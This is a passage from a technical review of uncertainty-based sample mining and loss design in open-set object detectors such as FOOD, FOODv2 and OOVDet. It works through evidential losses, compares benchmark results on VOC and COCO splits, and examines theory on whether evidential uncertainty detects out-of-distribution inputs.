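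A simple rule of this kind multiplies the unknown loss by $1 - \mathrm{IoU}$, the factor that also appears in *UADet*'s soft label. The two boxes would then get weights of 0.05 and 0.45. This protects well-placed boxes, but it could also teach the detector that a badly placed box around a horse is an unknown object. Han and colleagues report this type of false detection from OpenDet, which has no overlap weight, so the rule might make the problem worse.

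### Why the two aims conflict

The invented proposal starts with a vacuity of 0.27. If training removes all its evidence, the parameters become (1, 1, 1, 1) and vacuity rises to 1. If training instead raises the unknown parameter from 3 to 20 and leaves the others alone, the strength becomes 32 and vacuity falls to 0.125. Both results count as success under their own loss:

| State of the proposal | Parameters | Vacuity | Expected probability of "unknown" |
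|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on it | (8, 2, 3, 2) | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| All evidence removed | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Evidence added for "unknown" | (8, 2, 20, 2) | 0.125 | 0.63 |

Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}$ to a loss for the unknown class would set two incompatible targets for the same sample, because one term would remove the evidence that the other creates.

**The test-time score has to match the loss.** If training removes evidence, a vacuity threshold can reject the proposal, but the unknown output cannot, because all outputs have the same expected probability. If training adds unknown evidence, the unknown output is correctly the highest, but a vacuity threshold would accept the proposal as a confident prediction. A detector with an unknown output can still use vacuity if it leaves that output out of both the count and the sum. The vacuity in the third row is then 3/12,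 or 0.25, the same as before training. This score measures only whether evidence for the known classes and background is low, so it doesn't use what the unknown output has learned.

**The loss also affects the next round of mining.** If vacuity includes the unknown output, as in FOODv2, a proposal ranks lower as the network learns to classify it as unknown. The same happens with OpenDet's scores. A loss that removes evidence has the opposite effect. If the rule mines a badly lit horse by mistake, training lowers the horse's evidence, which raises its vacuity and makes the rule more likely to mine it again. The ordinary loss for "horse" counteracts this feedback, but a rare or few-shot class might not have enough examples to stop it.

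There are two ways to make the aims compatible. One is to treat "unknown" as the correct class in the 2018 loss, whose KL penalty removes evidence from every other output. This is consistent only if "unknown" replaces the proposal's original label, which is a serious drawback when many mined proposals show known objects.

The other uses a part of subjective logic that the usual "plus one" hides. Gao and colleagues give the probability of class $k$ as

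$$P_k = b_k + a_k u$$

where $b_k$ is the belief, $u$ the vacuity and $a_k$ the base rate, or prior probability. Adding one to every output amounts to equal base rates. If "unknown" had a base rate of 0.7 and the other three outputs had 0.1 each, an input without evidence would have a 0.7 probability of being unknown. With a total prior weight of 4 and evidence of (7, 1, 0, 1), the probability would be 0.57 for the labelled class and 0.22 for "unknown". Removing evidence would then move an input towards "unknown" automatically, and no loss would have to create evidence for it. The choice of base rate would, however, take over the role of the threshold.

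### Conditional evidence decoupling

Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unknown*, the preprint on their few-shot detector, keep the unknown output and let each mined proposal train two classes at once. They argue that a pseudo-unknown sample mixes known and unknown features, so the network should learn something about both from it. Their loss has one part for the unknown class and one for the training label $t$:

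$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{unk}} = \psi\Big(\sum_{j \neq t} \alpha_j\Big) - \psi(\alpha_{\text{unk}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{t} = \psi\Big(\sum_{j \neq \text{unk}} \alpha_j\Big) - \psi(\alpha_t)$$

The unknown and known losses use the digamma form of cross-entropy described with the 2018 method, except that each sum leaves out one parameter. The unknown loss omits the labelled class's parameter, and the known loss omits the unknown class's. Wu and colleagues left these out because evidence for one class would otherwise count against the other, which they say could stop training from converging.

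For the invented proposal, the unknown loss with the omission is $\psi(2+3+2) - \psi(3)$, or 0.95. Without the omission it is $\psi(15) - \psi(3)$, or 1.75. The gradient shows why the difference matters. With $\psi_1$ for the trigamma function,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}^{\text{unk}}}{\partial \alpha_t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with the omission} \\ \psi_1(S) = \psi_1(15) \approx 0.069 & \text{without it} \end{cases}$$

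Gradient descent lowers a parameter when its gradient is positive, so only the version without the omission lowers the evidence for the labelled class. With exponential evidence, the gradient at each logit is the gradient at the parameter times the evidence, so most of the downward push is on the labelled class, which has seven of the eleven units.

The table compares all the losses on this proposal. Each number is the change that gradient descent would make to a logit, before multiplying by the learning rate. The OpenDet row leaves out the loss's weight, and the FOOD row uses a slope of 1.

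| Loss | Labelled class | Other known class | Unknown | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL towards the flat Dirichlet | −1.22 | +0.11 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
| Vacuity reward | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Evidential unknown loss, no omission | −0.48 | −0.07 | +0.65 | −0.07 |
| Evidential unknown loss, with omission | 0 | −0.15 | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| OpenDet | 0 | −0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| FOOD | 0 | 0 | +0.33 | 0 |

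The KL penalty even raises the two outputs with the least evidence, because a more balanced Dirichlet is closer to a flat one. The penalty would lower these two outputs as well once the labelled class no longer dominated.

#### Weights from objectness

Wu and colleagues combine the two losses with an object perception score $s$, the geometric mean of a proposal's objectness and its centerness. Centerness estimates how centrally the box sits on an object. Both scores come from a region proposal network with a separate image encoder, which the researchers trained on its own to reduce overfitting to the known classes. The weights are reversed between the two groups:

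$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}} = (1-s)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{unk}} + s\,\mathcal{L}^{t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} = s\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{unk}} + (1-s)\,\mathcal{L}^{t}$$

A high-scoring foreground box probably fits the labelled object well, so the known loss gets most of the weight. The unknown loss gets most of the weight for a high-scoring background box, because the box probably contains an unlabelled object. If the invented proposal is a foreground box with a score of 0.8, its known loss of 0.43 and unknown loss of 0.95 combine to 0.53. A gradient step raises the labelled class by 0.26 and "unknown" by 0.10, and lowers the other two.

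These weights reduce the problem that top-$k$ mining always selects a fixed number of proposals. If it selects a patch of grass with a score of 0.05, 95% of the weight goes to "background". The weights help less when it selects part of a labelled horse. With an objectness of 0.9 and a centerness of 0.4, that proposal has a score of 0.6, so 60% of the weight goes to "unknown" if the overlap is small enough to put it in the background group. *UADet* would lower that share directly through the IoU term.

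#### What the omissions change

The worry about convergence seems overstated. If both losses kept all the parameters, their weighted sum would be close to cross-entropy with a soft label. A sample with a foreground score of 0.8 would have a stable target of roughly 80% for the labelled class and 20% for "unknown". The drawback would be a lower probability for the correct class, as with the mined horse and its equal split.

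Omitting these terms removes that target. Both losses approach zero when the labelled class and "unknown" have far more evidence than the other outputs, whatever the ratio between those two. The score $s$ still influences how strongly training pushes each class, but it no longer sets how the probability should be divided between them. That division depends on the ordinary classification loss, which favours the label, so the model learns to rank "unknown" second, as in OpenDet. Wu and colleagues found that restoring the omitted terms lowered accuracy on the known classes, as one would expect from this account.

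As printed, the denominator of their classification loss sums over only the $K$ known classes and excludes "unknown" and "background". With this denominator, neither this loss nor $\mathcal{L}^{t}$ would ever lower the unknown output on a known object, and nothing would stop that output from growing. In practice, the sum presumably covers all $K+2$ outputs.

The size of the evidence also makes the loss less evidential than its name suggests. For large $x$, $\psi(x)$ is almost exactly $\log x - 1/(2x)$. At a similarity of 0.20, the evidence is about $5 \times 10^8$, so the difference between the digamma function and the logarithm is around $10^{-9}$, and the "plus one" is equally negligible. The unknown loss then becomes

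$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{unk}} \approx -\log \frac{e_{\text{unk}}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e_j}$$

which is OpenDet's loss without the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$. What distinguishes conditional evidence decoupling from OpenDet at this scale is the added known loss and the objectness weights, since the Dirichlet distribution makes hardly any difference to the numbers.

#### Correcting one position in the feature map

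Wu and colleagues add an abnormality calibration loss for the most suspicious part of each mined proposal. They find the position in the feature map with the largest average attribution gradient, project its features into the space that images and text share, and compute class logits $z'$ for that position alone. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, the loss for one position is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}} = -\sum_{j \le K,\; j \neq t} \log \sigma(-z'_j) \;-\; H\,\log \sigma(z'_{\text{unk}})$$

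$H$ is the entropy of the local class probabilities divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. The first term lowers the logit of every known class except the labelled one, and the second raises "unknown" in proportion to the entropy.

This loss can correct the confident mistake that many of the other methods do not correct. For an unlabelled zebra in the background group, "horse" is a wrong class and remains in the sum. A local "horse" logit of 6 adds 6.0 to the loss, and the gradient pushes it down at almost full strength. The term for "unknown" contributes little here because a confident output has low entropy. The correction happens only if the mining rule selects the zebra, and it acts on one position, not on the features of the whole box.

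### Moving features into low-density regions

*OOVDet* adds a loss that applies to the features of mined samples rather than to their class outputs. Su, Huang and Chen assume that known objects form dense clusters in the network's feature space and that unknown objects fall in the gaps between these clusters. Their low-density constraint pushes pseudo-OOD samples out of the clusters in three steps.

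The first is to store a bank of $N$ features from known objects. Next, the method estimates the density around each mined sample $z$ with a Gaussian kernel, which counts known features and gives more weight to closer ones:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{N\,(\sqrt{2\pi}\,h)^{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\|z - z_i\|^2 / (2h^2)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a known feature's influence fades with distance. The loss finally penalises only samples whose density is above a threshold $\hat\tau$:

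$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LD}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} p_{t,j}\,(1-p_{t,j})^{a}\,\max\big(\log \hat p(z_j) - \log \hat\tau,\; 0\big)$$

The method computes the loss separately for the foreground and background groups, and $B$ is the number of mined samples in the group. The weight has the same form as OpenDet's and equals it when the exponent $a$ is 1.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose three known features lie at 0, 1 and 6, the bandwidth is 1 and the threshold is 0.05. A mined sample at 2 has a density of 0.099, so its penalty before weighting is log(0.099/0.05), or 0.68. The gradient pushes it away from a weighted average of the known features, here 0.82, and towards the gap on its right. A sample at 3.5 has a density of 0.012 and no penalty. Because the penalty is zero below the threshold, the loss does not push samples infinitely far away.

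In high dimensions, the density can be too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. With 1,024 dimensions and a bandwidth of 1, the factor $(\sqrt{2\pi}\,h)^{-d}$ is about $e^{-941}$, which rounds to zero unless the program works with logarithms throughout. The threshold has to be correspondingly small, and it no longer applies if the bandwidth or number of dimensions changes.

Low density also doesn't guarantee rejection. The classifier in *OOVDet* compares the direction of a proposal's features with that of each text prompt. If the features have no fixed length, the network could satisfy the density constraint by lengthening a mined sample's features, which moves them away from the cluster without changing any cosine similarity. Scaling all features to unit length before measuring the density would prevent this.

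The density loss has no output for "unknown", so the detector creates one separately. It adds random noise to the text embeddings of the known classes and uses the candidate furthest from them by Mahalanobis distance as the prompt for "unknown". This prompt is synthetic, while the image samples for the boundary come from mining. The density loss can move mined samples out of the known clusters, but it doesn't itself pull them towards the prompt.

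OpenDet seeks a similar geometry with a contrastive loss that draws known proposals of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, leaving more empty space between clusters. Because this loss needs only known objects, a poorly chosen pseudo-OOD sample cannot affect it. In *OOVDet*, by contrast, a horse mined as a pseudo-OOD sample can be pushed out of the horse cluster.

### Weights and schedules

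The extra losses compete with ordinary classification, so their weights determine how much known-class accuracy could be lost. OpenDet multiplies its unknown loss by 0.5 after the short warm-up. The weight of its contrastive loss falls linearly from 0.1 to zero, because Han and colleagues wanted the classification and unknown losses to converge better towards the end. Training therefore forms compact clusters of the known classes early and emphasises the boundary around them later.

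Wu and colleagues instead increase the weight $\lambda_t$ of their unknown loss from 0.0001 to 1 during training. One reason to start small is that the detector has not yet learned the known classes well, so the proposals it mines may be ordinary known objects. A strong unknown loss would teach the new output to respond to them. The 2018 evidential loss phases in its KL penalty for a related reason.

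The temperature of 0.01 is another reason for the small weight. Suppose a proposal has a similarity of 0.15 to the prompt for "unknown" and 0.20 to the prompt for one wrong class. Dividing the gap by the temperature gives 5, so the unknown loss is about 5.0 before weighting, even though the two similarities are close. A weight of 0.0001 reduces the loss to 0.0005, so the prompts for the known classes can settle before the unknown loss begins to change the space around them.

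The starting value had a surprisingly large effect: unknown recall was 63.2% with a start of 0.1, 75.1% with 0.001 and 79.9% with 0.0001. If the weight rose in a straight line to 1, schedules starting at 0.001 and 0.0001 would never differ by more than 0.0009, which is far too little to explain the gap. The results fit an exponential rise better, for example

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0^{\,1 - t/T}$$

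where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the last one. Starting from 0.0001, this weight is 0.01 halfway through training and 0.1 after three quarters. The detector would then learn most of what it knows about the unknown class in the final quarter.

However, Han and colleagues' detector did worse when they added the unknown output only after normal training. This can be compatible with the finding of Wu and colleagues, who keep a small unknown loss from the beginning and start from RegionCLIP, which has already learned to match image regions with text. A detector that learns its known classes from scratch may need a different schedule.

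## Which way of selecting samples works best in experiments?

No selection rule consistently works best. Changing only the uncertainty score has little effect on the share of unknown objects that the detector finds, although it can greatly change how many of them the detector mistakes for known objects. The base model and whether the detector trains an output for unknown objects make a much larger difference.

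### The two benchmarks

Most of the results come from two benchmarks that Su, Zhang and Zhou (2022) built from PASCAL VOC and COCO in *Towards Few-Shot Open-Set Object Detection*, the first version of the FOOD paper.

| | VOC10-5-5 | VOC-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes with many examples | 10 VOC classes, such as bird, chair and cow | All 20 VOC classes |
| Few-shot classes | Dining table, dog, horse, motorbike, person | 20 COCO classes, such as zebra, bench and oven |
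| Unknown classes | Potted plant, sheep, sofa, train, TV monitor | 40 COCO classes, such as pizza, kite and cup |
| Test images | VOC 2007 test set | COCO 2017 validation set |

The detector gets one labelled example of each few-shot class in a one-shot test and ten in a ten-shot test. Some unknown classes in VOC10-5-5 closely resemble known ones, such as sheep and cows. VOC-COCO is supposed to avoid having unlabelled unknown objects in the training images, but it may do so only partly, since its unknown classes include cups, bowls and forks, which are likely to appear in VOC photographs of dining tables.

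### Four scores in one detector

Wu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained their few-shot detector on one-shot VOC10-5-5 with each of four mining scores and kept the rest of the method the same. Lower wilderness impact (WI) and absolute open-set error (AOSE) are better.

| Mining score | Unknown recall | AOSE | WI | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional energy, from FOOD | 78.90% | 896 | 4.57 | 52.39 |
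| Evidential uncertainty, from FOODv2 | 78.79% | 884 | 4.87 | 52.95 |
| GAIA-Z | 79.64% | 949 | 4.47 | 53.69 |
| Wu and colleagues' gradient score | 79.88% | 460 | 4.12 | 51.94 |

The four recalls lie within 1.1 points of each other, but mining by the gradient score roughly halves AOSE. This is possible because a detector may draw both an "unknown" box and a "cow" box around the same sheep, which then counts as both found and an open-set error. Mining by the gradient score apparently removes many of these mislabeled boxes without finding more unknown objects.

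Part of the fall in AOSE could come from generally lower confidence in known classes. The gradient score has the lowest mAP of the four and improves WI by only 8% over GAIA-Z. In the earlier Faster R-CNN example, a higher score threshold also removed thousands of open-set errors without improving WI.

The halving doesn't seem to depend on one particular loss. Wu and colleagues also tried the evidential and gradient scores with FOODv2's loss, which takes box overlap into account. This gives four combinations, with the following AOSE:

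| Mining score | FOODv2's loss | Wu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential uncertainty | 1,042 | 884 |
| Gradient score | 706 | 460 |

The gradient score lowers AOSE by 32% with one loss and 48% with the other. Changing the loss lowers it by 15% or 35%, depending on the score, so the score has the larger effect here. Unknown recall stays between 77.3% and 79.9% in all four combinations of score and loss.

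The number of mined samples doesn't explain the result either. As $k$ rises from 1 to 10, AOSE with the gradient score rises from 420 to 588, still well below 884. The paper does not state whether the detectors with borrowed scores kept the calibration loss, which also uses gradients. But removing that loss from the full detector raises AOSE only to 539, so the loss could account for at most a small part of the gap.

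Chance is harder to rule out, because the results have no standard deviations and a one-shot result depends heavily on which single example the detector gets. Wu and colleagues describe their appendix results as averages of ten runs, but one AOSE is 501.17, which cannot be the average of ten whole numbers. The two energy and evidential results are whole numbers, 896.00 and 884.00. That may be a coincidence, or each may come from a single run.

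The advantage also shrinks on VOC-COCO. There Wu and colleagues did not swap the score alone, but they did put the mining rules and losses of OpenDet and FOODv2 into their own framework:

| Examples per few-shot class | AOSE, OpenDet's rule and loss | AOSE, FOODv2's rule and loss | AOSE, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 797 | 945 | 639 |
| 5 | 742 | 836 | 809 |
| 10 | 934 | 1,047 | 856 |
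| 30 | 1,464 | 1,442 | 1,339 |

The full method makes 20% fewer errors than the better of the two alternatives with one training example, 9% more with five, and 7 to 8% fewer with ten or thirty. Even on VOC10-5-5, its advantage over OpenDet's rule and loss falls from 41% with one example to 18% with three. The gradient score may halve confusions with known classes, but the evidence for an effect that large comes from one-shot training on one benchmark.

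### How much of the result comes from the score?

Wu and colleagues' detector has an unknown recall of zero when trained without a loss for the unknown class. Adding that loss raises recall to 79.63% and cuts AOSE from 2,314 to 616, but lowers mAP on the known classes from 57.79 to 49.76. The final version recovers about two points of the lost mAP.

The zero recall follows from the design, because ordinary training never teaches the model to score the unknown output highest. Almost any positive examples would probably raise recall above zero. The increase shows that training the unknown output works, but not that the examples have to be uncertain.

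The base model also accounts for a large share of the differences in results. On one-shot VOC10-5-5, OpenDet originally had an unknown recall of 33.64%, and FOODv2 had 60.03%. When Wu and colleagues moved both methods into their framework, which uses RegionCLIP and a separately trained proposal network, OpenDet's recall rose to 78.56% and FOODv2's to 77.28%. FOODv2 went from leading by 26 points to trailing by about 1 point. We can therefore learn little about the mining rules by comparing the published detectors.

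The same caution applies to FOODv2's improvement over FOOD on VOC-COCO. The reported 12.87% is a gain in percentage points, from a mean unknown recall of 20.1% to 33.0%. Wu and colleagues list no WI or AOSE for the original FOODv2, so their comparison doesn't show whether FOODv2 also mistook fewer unknown objects for known ones.

Su and colleagues tested mining scores within FOOD itself, on ten-shot VOC-COCO, and averaged the results over ten runs:

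| Proposals mined first | F-score, unknown class | AOSE | WI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest top probability | 20.34 | 1,333 | 10.08 |
| Lowest unknown logit | 17.29 | 1,449 | 10.16 |
| Highest entropy | 18.18 | 1,573 | 9.24 |
| Highest energy, all classes | 20.43 | 1,289 | 8.10 |
| Highest conditional energy | 21.00 | 1,099 | 7.95 |

An F-score combines precision and recall, but these values fit a version that weights recall a hundred times as heavily as precision ($\beta = 10$), so they nearly equal recall. Much as in the later test, the choice of mining score changes recall by a few points and affects confusions more. With FOOD's modified classifier but no unknown loss, AOSE was 1,659. Mining by entropy lowered it by 5%, and mining by conditional energy lowered it by 34%.

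Selecting the proposals with the lowest unknown logit seems close to the opposite of a sensible rule, because it picks those to which the unknown output responds least. It still reached an unknown recall of 17.55%, more than four fifths of the 21.48% for conditional energy. However, the rule isn't a neutral control, because training raises the unknown logit of each selected proposal and so makes it less likely to be selected again. The rule may therefore spread its choices over a wide range of proposals.

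Where the samples come from matters more than their exact ranking. FOOD did much worse without background proposals, and Su and colleagues found that its performance levelled off at about four background proposals per foreground proposal. Wu and colleagues always included some background, and their unknown recall stayed between 79.3% and 80.3% as the ratio varied from 1:1 to 1:5.

Other parts of FOOD affected results at least as much as the mining score did. Its modified classifier raised unknown recall from 16.69% to 21.48%, a larger change than the difference between the worst and best mining scores with reported recall. Averaging the network's weights over training raised recall further to 24.87% and lowered AOSE to 856.

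The experiments with FOOD, the gradient-scoring detector and *OOVDet* do not include a control that selects the same number of proposals at random from each group and trains on them with the same loss. If training on random proposals also let the detector find about 79% of unknown objects, selecting by uncertainty would be unnecessary for recall, though it might still reduce confusions. In ATOM, harder outliers worked better than randomly chosen ones, but its pool consisted almost entirely of real outliers, unlike a detector's proposals.

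### A larger lead with unstable settings

*OOVDet* reports a clearer win. Its main benchmark, OOV-VOC, splits the VOC classes into groups of the same sizes as VOC10-5-5, but the detector gets only the names of the five middle classes, without training images for them. *OOVDet* found 56.42% of the unknown objects, compared with 47.71% for the best competitor, which mined samples by the largest softmax probability. On the COCO version, the recalls were 27.60% and 22.83%.

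The competing methods also allow a second, rougher comparison of mining scores, because Su, Huang and Chen built the image-only methods mainly by adding other papers' mining rules to RegionCLIP and training with OpenDet's loss.

| Source of the mining rule | Recall, OOV-VOC | AOSE, OOV-VOC | Recall, OOV-COCO | AOSE, OOV-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 47.71% | 2,651 | 18.92% | 4,773 |
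| OpenDet | 46.61% | 2,439 | 21.98% | 5,228 |
| GAIA | 45.56% | 2,260 | 16.14% | 5,148 |
| FOODv2, evidential | 44.06% | 2,641 | 22.14% | 4,878 |
| Energy | 43.58% | 2,381 | 21.56% | 4,278 |
| FOOD, conditional energy | 42.38% | 2,727 | 21.55% | 5,194 |
| EDL, evidential | 40.83% | 2,702 | 20.45% | 4,301 |

The softmax rule ranks first in recall on one benchmark but sixth of seven on the other. Ordinary energy produces fewer confusions than conditional energy on both benchmarks, the reverse of what Su and colleagues found in FOOD. The two evidential rules differ by more than three points on OOV-VOC, so implementation details may matter as much as the kind of score.

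Wu and colleagues' adapted detector had the lowest AOSE of the competing methods on OOV-VOC, at 2,228, but the second highest on OOV-COCO, at 5,596. This fits the detector's published results, where its advantage was much larger on VOC. Even on OOV-VOC, its AOSE was only 6% lower than plain energy mining's.

It is unclear how much of *OOVDet*'s lead comes from its mining score. No experiment in the paper or its appendices replaces that score while keeping the text prompts and the low-density loss, and the competing methods also differ from *OOVDet* in those two parts.

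The prompts matter for some measures. When Su, Huang and Chen replaced their rewritten prompts with a simple template, unknown recall fell only to 54.13%, but average precision for unknown objects fell from 10.65 to 3.58, below the 5.50 of the competitor that mined by softmax probability. A stronger image network raised unknown recall to 74.53%, a bigger gain than *OOVDet*'s lead over any competitor.

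Small changes to the settings have effects of a similar size. The default is three samples per group and a kernel bandwidth of 0.8:

| Samples per group, $k$ | Unknown recall | mAP, classes without training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.10% | 21.29 |
| 3 | 56.42% | 21.40 |
| 5 | 71.70% | 16.85 |
| 10 | 53.58% | 19.56 |

The paper describes larger values of $k$ as increasing recall, but recall is lower at $k=10$ than at $k=3$. By contrast, recall in the detector of Wu and colleagues varied by only 2.3 points over the same range of $k$. The researchers preferred the default value for its accuracy on the named classes. Another value gives higher recall, so they did not choose the default to maximize their lead on that measure. At $k=5$, the detector may gain recall partly by calling objects of the untrained but named classes "unknown". The lead of 8.7 points over the best competitor is smaller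 than the change from $k=3$ to either neighbouring value. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

Bandwidth has an even stranger effect:

| Kernel bandwidth, $h$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | 69.25% | 2.77% | 0.32% | 7.93% | 26.82% | 54.42% | 56.42% | 73.31% | 70.54% |

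Su, Huang and Chen explain that a bandwidth that is too small makes the density estimate unstable. That doesn't explain why recall is higher at 0.1 than at the default. The density formula suggests another possibility. If a mined sample lies at about the same distance $r$ from every stored feature, its log density is

$$\log \hat p = -d \log(\sqrt{2\pi}\,h) - \frac{r^2}{2h^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. As $h$ grows, this value first rises and then falls. With 1,024 dimensions and an invented $r^2$ of 40, it is −583 at a bandwidth of 0.1, 207 at 0.2, −311 at 0.5 and −744 at 0.8. Suppose the log threshold is fixed at −400. Of the bandwidths in the table, the loss would then penalize this sample only at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are the three with recall below 10%.

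If the real features behave like this, the detector finds unknown objects best when its low-density loss is mostly inactive. A run without that loss would test this, but the paper doesn't report recall for one.

### Who ran the tests

Binyi Su co-wrote the papers on all four detectors (FOOD, FOODv2, the gradient-scoring detector and *OOVDet*), and Hua Zhang and Zhong Zhou co-wrote the first three. The shared benchmarks make the results easier to compare, but the same researchers designed the scores, set up the tests and adapted many of the competing methods.

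Other groups have retested some of the complete detectors. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) describes retraining OpenDet and several rivals under one configuration, and *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) compares detectors on Open Images, another large photograph collection. In the second paper's tests on animal classes, OpenDet's AOSE averaged 25,252 over four divisions of the classes, and plain Faster R-CNN's averaged 11,252. Their WI values, 41.1 and 37.6, differed by much less than the spread between divisions. In the results of Han and colleagues, by contrast, OpenDet made fewer errors than Faster R-CNN. A gain on VOC and COCO may therefore disappear on other images, even for a complete detector. Neither comparison isolates the mining score, so neither confirms or refutes Wu and colleagues' finding that AOSE halved.

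## Does high evidential uncertainty really mark out-of-distribution inputs?

Mining by evidential uncertainty assumes that the uncertainty score is high where the model lacks knowledge. The detector experiments cannot test this assumption because they evaluate the finished detector, not the score. Theoretical work on evidential classifiers addresses the assumption, and most of the results count against it.

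If a score measures lack of knowledge, it should fall as the network is trained on more examples of the same kind of input. But more examples won't resolve ambiguity, as when a blurred silhouette could equally well be a horse or a large bird.

### Why unlimited data need not remove the uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the learned uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited training data. Their result covers the loss of the Posterior Network, an evidential classifier that derives its evidence from estimated densities of the training data. For a sample with label $y$, the loss is

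$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D(p \mid \alpha)}\big[-\log p_y\big] - \lambda\, h$$

where $h$ is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term alone would favour unlimited evidence, even after a handful of samples. The second favours a spread-out Dirichlet. Where they balance depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses, and not on the number of samples.

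At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Shen, Ryu and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where the balance lies for a wider class of losses. Their argument has three steps:

1. Several evidential losses that look different are the same loss in disguise. Each one pulls the network's Dirichlet towards a target with parameter $1+\nu$ for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, where $\nu = 1/\lambda$.
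2. Similar inputs can carry different labels. If class $k$ has a true probability of $\eta_k(x)$ at input $x$, the output with the lowest average loss is $\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\,\eta_k(x)$.
3. The probabilities $\eta_k(x)$ sum to one, so the total evidence is always $\nu$ and the vacuity is always $K/(K+\nu)$. The number of training samples does not appear.

Suppose $\nu$ is 10 and the classes are car, bird and horse. The ideal outputs for a clear photograph of a horse and for the silhouette are then:

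| Input | Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | (1, 1, 11) | 0.23 | 0.065 | −3.14 |
| Silhouette, horse or bird | (1, 6, 6) | 0.23 | 0.069 | −2.21 |

Vacuity is the same for both images, but mutual information and differential entropy are higher for the silhouette, even though the network may have seen both kinds of image equally often. So on known inputs, these two scores vary with ambiguity.

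The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to produce any output, and training that reaches the best possible solution. It also requires a particular direction of the KL divergence, which excludes the original Prior Network of 2018. To see whether real networks behave this way, Shen and colleagues trained four methods on CIFAR-10 samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with the amount of data, but the average mutual information on held-out images hardly changed. Two of the methods, the Posterior Network and its successor, multiply their evidence by the training set size. *Improved Evidential Deep Learning via a Mixture of Dirichlet Distributions* (Ryu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, had already noted that this formula seems to avoid the problem but does not in practice.

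How damaging this is depends on what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean. Ryu and colleagues point out that some researchers use the term for uncertainty about which model is right, which more data should reduce, while others use it for a mismatch between an input and the training distribution. Mining needs only the second kind. Constant vacuity on known inputs would do no harm if vacuity were reliably higher on unknown inputs. But the theorem covers only inputs like the training data, so it neither supports nor rules out high vacuity elsewhere.

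The loss sets a target for uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs only if training includes such inputs. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors. If the Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials of the logits, their sum is $S = e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the energy score. The target energy for a known input is then $-\log(K+\nu)$, while a loss term that pulls OOD samples towards the flat Dirichlet gives them a target of $-\log K$. With ten classes and $\nu = 100$, these targets are −4.70 and −2.30. The network learns to separate whichever two sets of samples it receives, so if the OOD samples are mined, high uncertainty indicates that an input resembles the mined samples.

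### How ambiguity raises vacuity under the 2018 loss

Shen and colleagues write the penalty in the 2018 evidential loss as if it covered the evidence for every class. The original penalty leaves out the correct class, which changes the ideal output.

With two classes and the penalty at full weight, if an input always has the same label, evidence for that class is not penalised and keeps lowering the squared error. The optimal evidence is therefore unlimited, and vacuity falls to 0. If the input has each label half the time, evidence for either class is wrong half the time. The average loss is then lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence per class, which gives a vacuity of 0.89. More data would not change this, so under the original loss, vacuity can be close to its maximum even when the network has nothing left to learn about an input.

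*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) found a similar link in networks trained on image and text datasets, including handwritten digits, newsgroup articles and film reviews. In ordinary evidential networks, Dirichlet strength tended to be higher for classes with higher recall. On text, simple classifiers trained only on the strength, a single number per input, could sometimes identify the class as accurately as the full network did. If strength measured only unfamiliarity, it would not carry so much information about the class.

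The link was absent or very weak in Prior Networks and GEN, which both train with OOD samples. The study attributes the difference to those samples. This is plausible, since training on them lowers the network's strength for a reason other than misclassification. But the methods differ in other ways too. For example, Prior Networks set a target strength for every labelled sample, which the 2018 loss does not.

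Because of this link, a disproportionate share of the mined samples will come from the classes a detector recognises least well, which probably include the few-shot classes. Training on OOD samples might weaken the link and so gradually improve the score. However, unlike the outliers in that study, mined samples include hard examples of the poorly recognised classes, and removing evidence from those examples would strengthen the link.

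### Evidence scaled by density

*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) derives the same fixed target in a different way, which explains more clearly why extra data doesn't help. It shows that evidential training is a form of variational inference, which uses a simple distribution to approximate one that is hard to compute. The evidential loss it analyses combines the expected cross-entropy with a penalty on the evidence for every class.

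The statistical model behind this loss gives each training image its own vector of class probabilities, drawn independently from a flat Dirichlet. Each image has one label, which counts as $\nu$ observations. The posterior for an image labelled "horse" is therefore a Dirichlet with $\nu$ units of evidence for that class, and the network learns to output this distribution. A second photograph of a horse has a separate probability vector, so it adds no evidence to the first. The network combines information across images to learn which class to predict, but the evidence behind each prediction stays at $\nu$. With ten classes, the vacuity of a perfectly fitted training image is 0.91 if $\nu$ is 1 and 0.09 if $\nu$ is 100.

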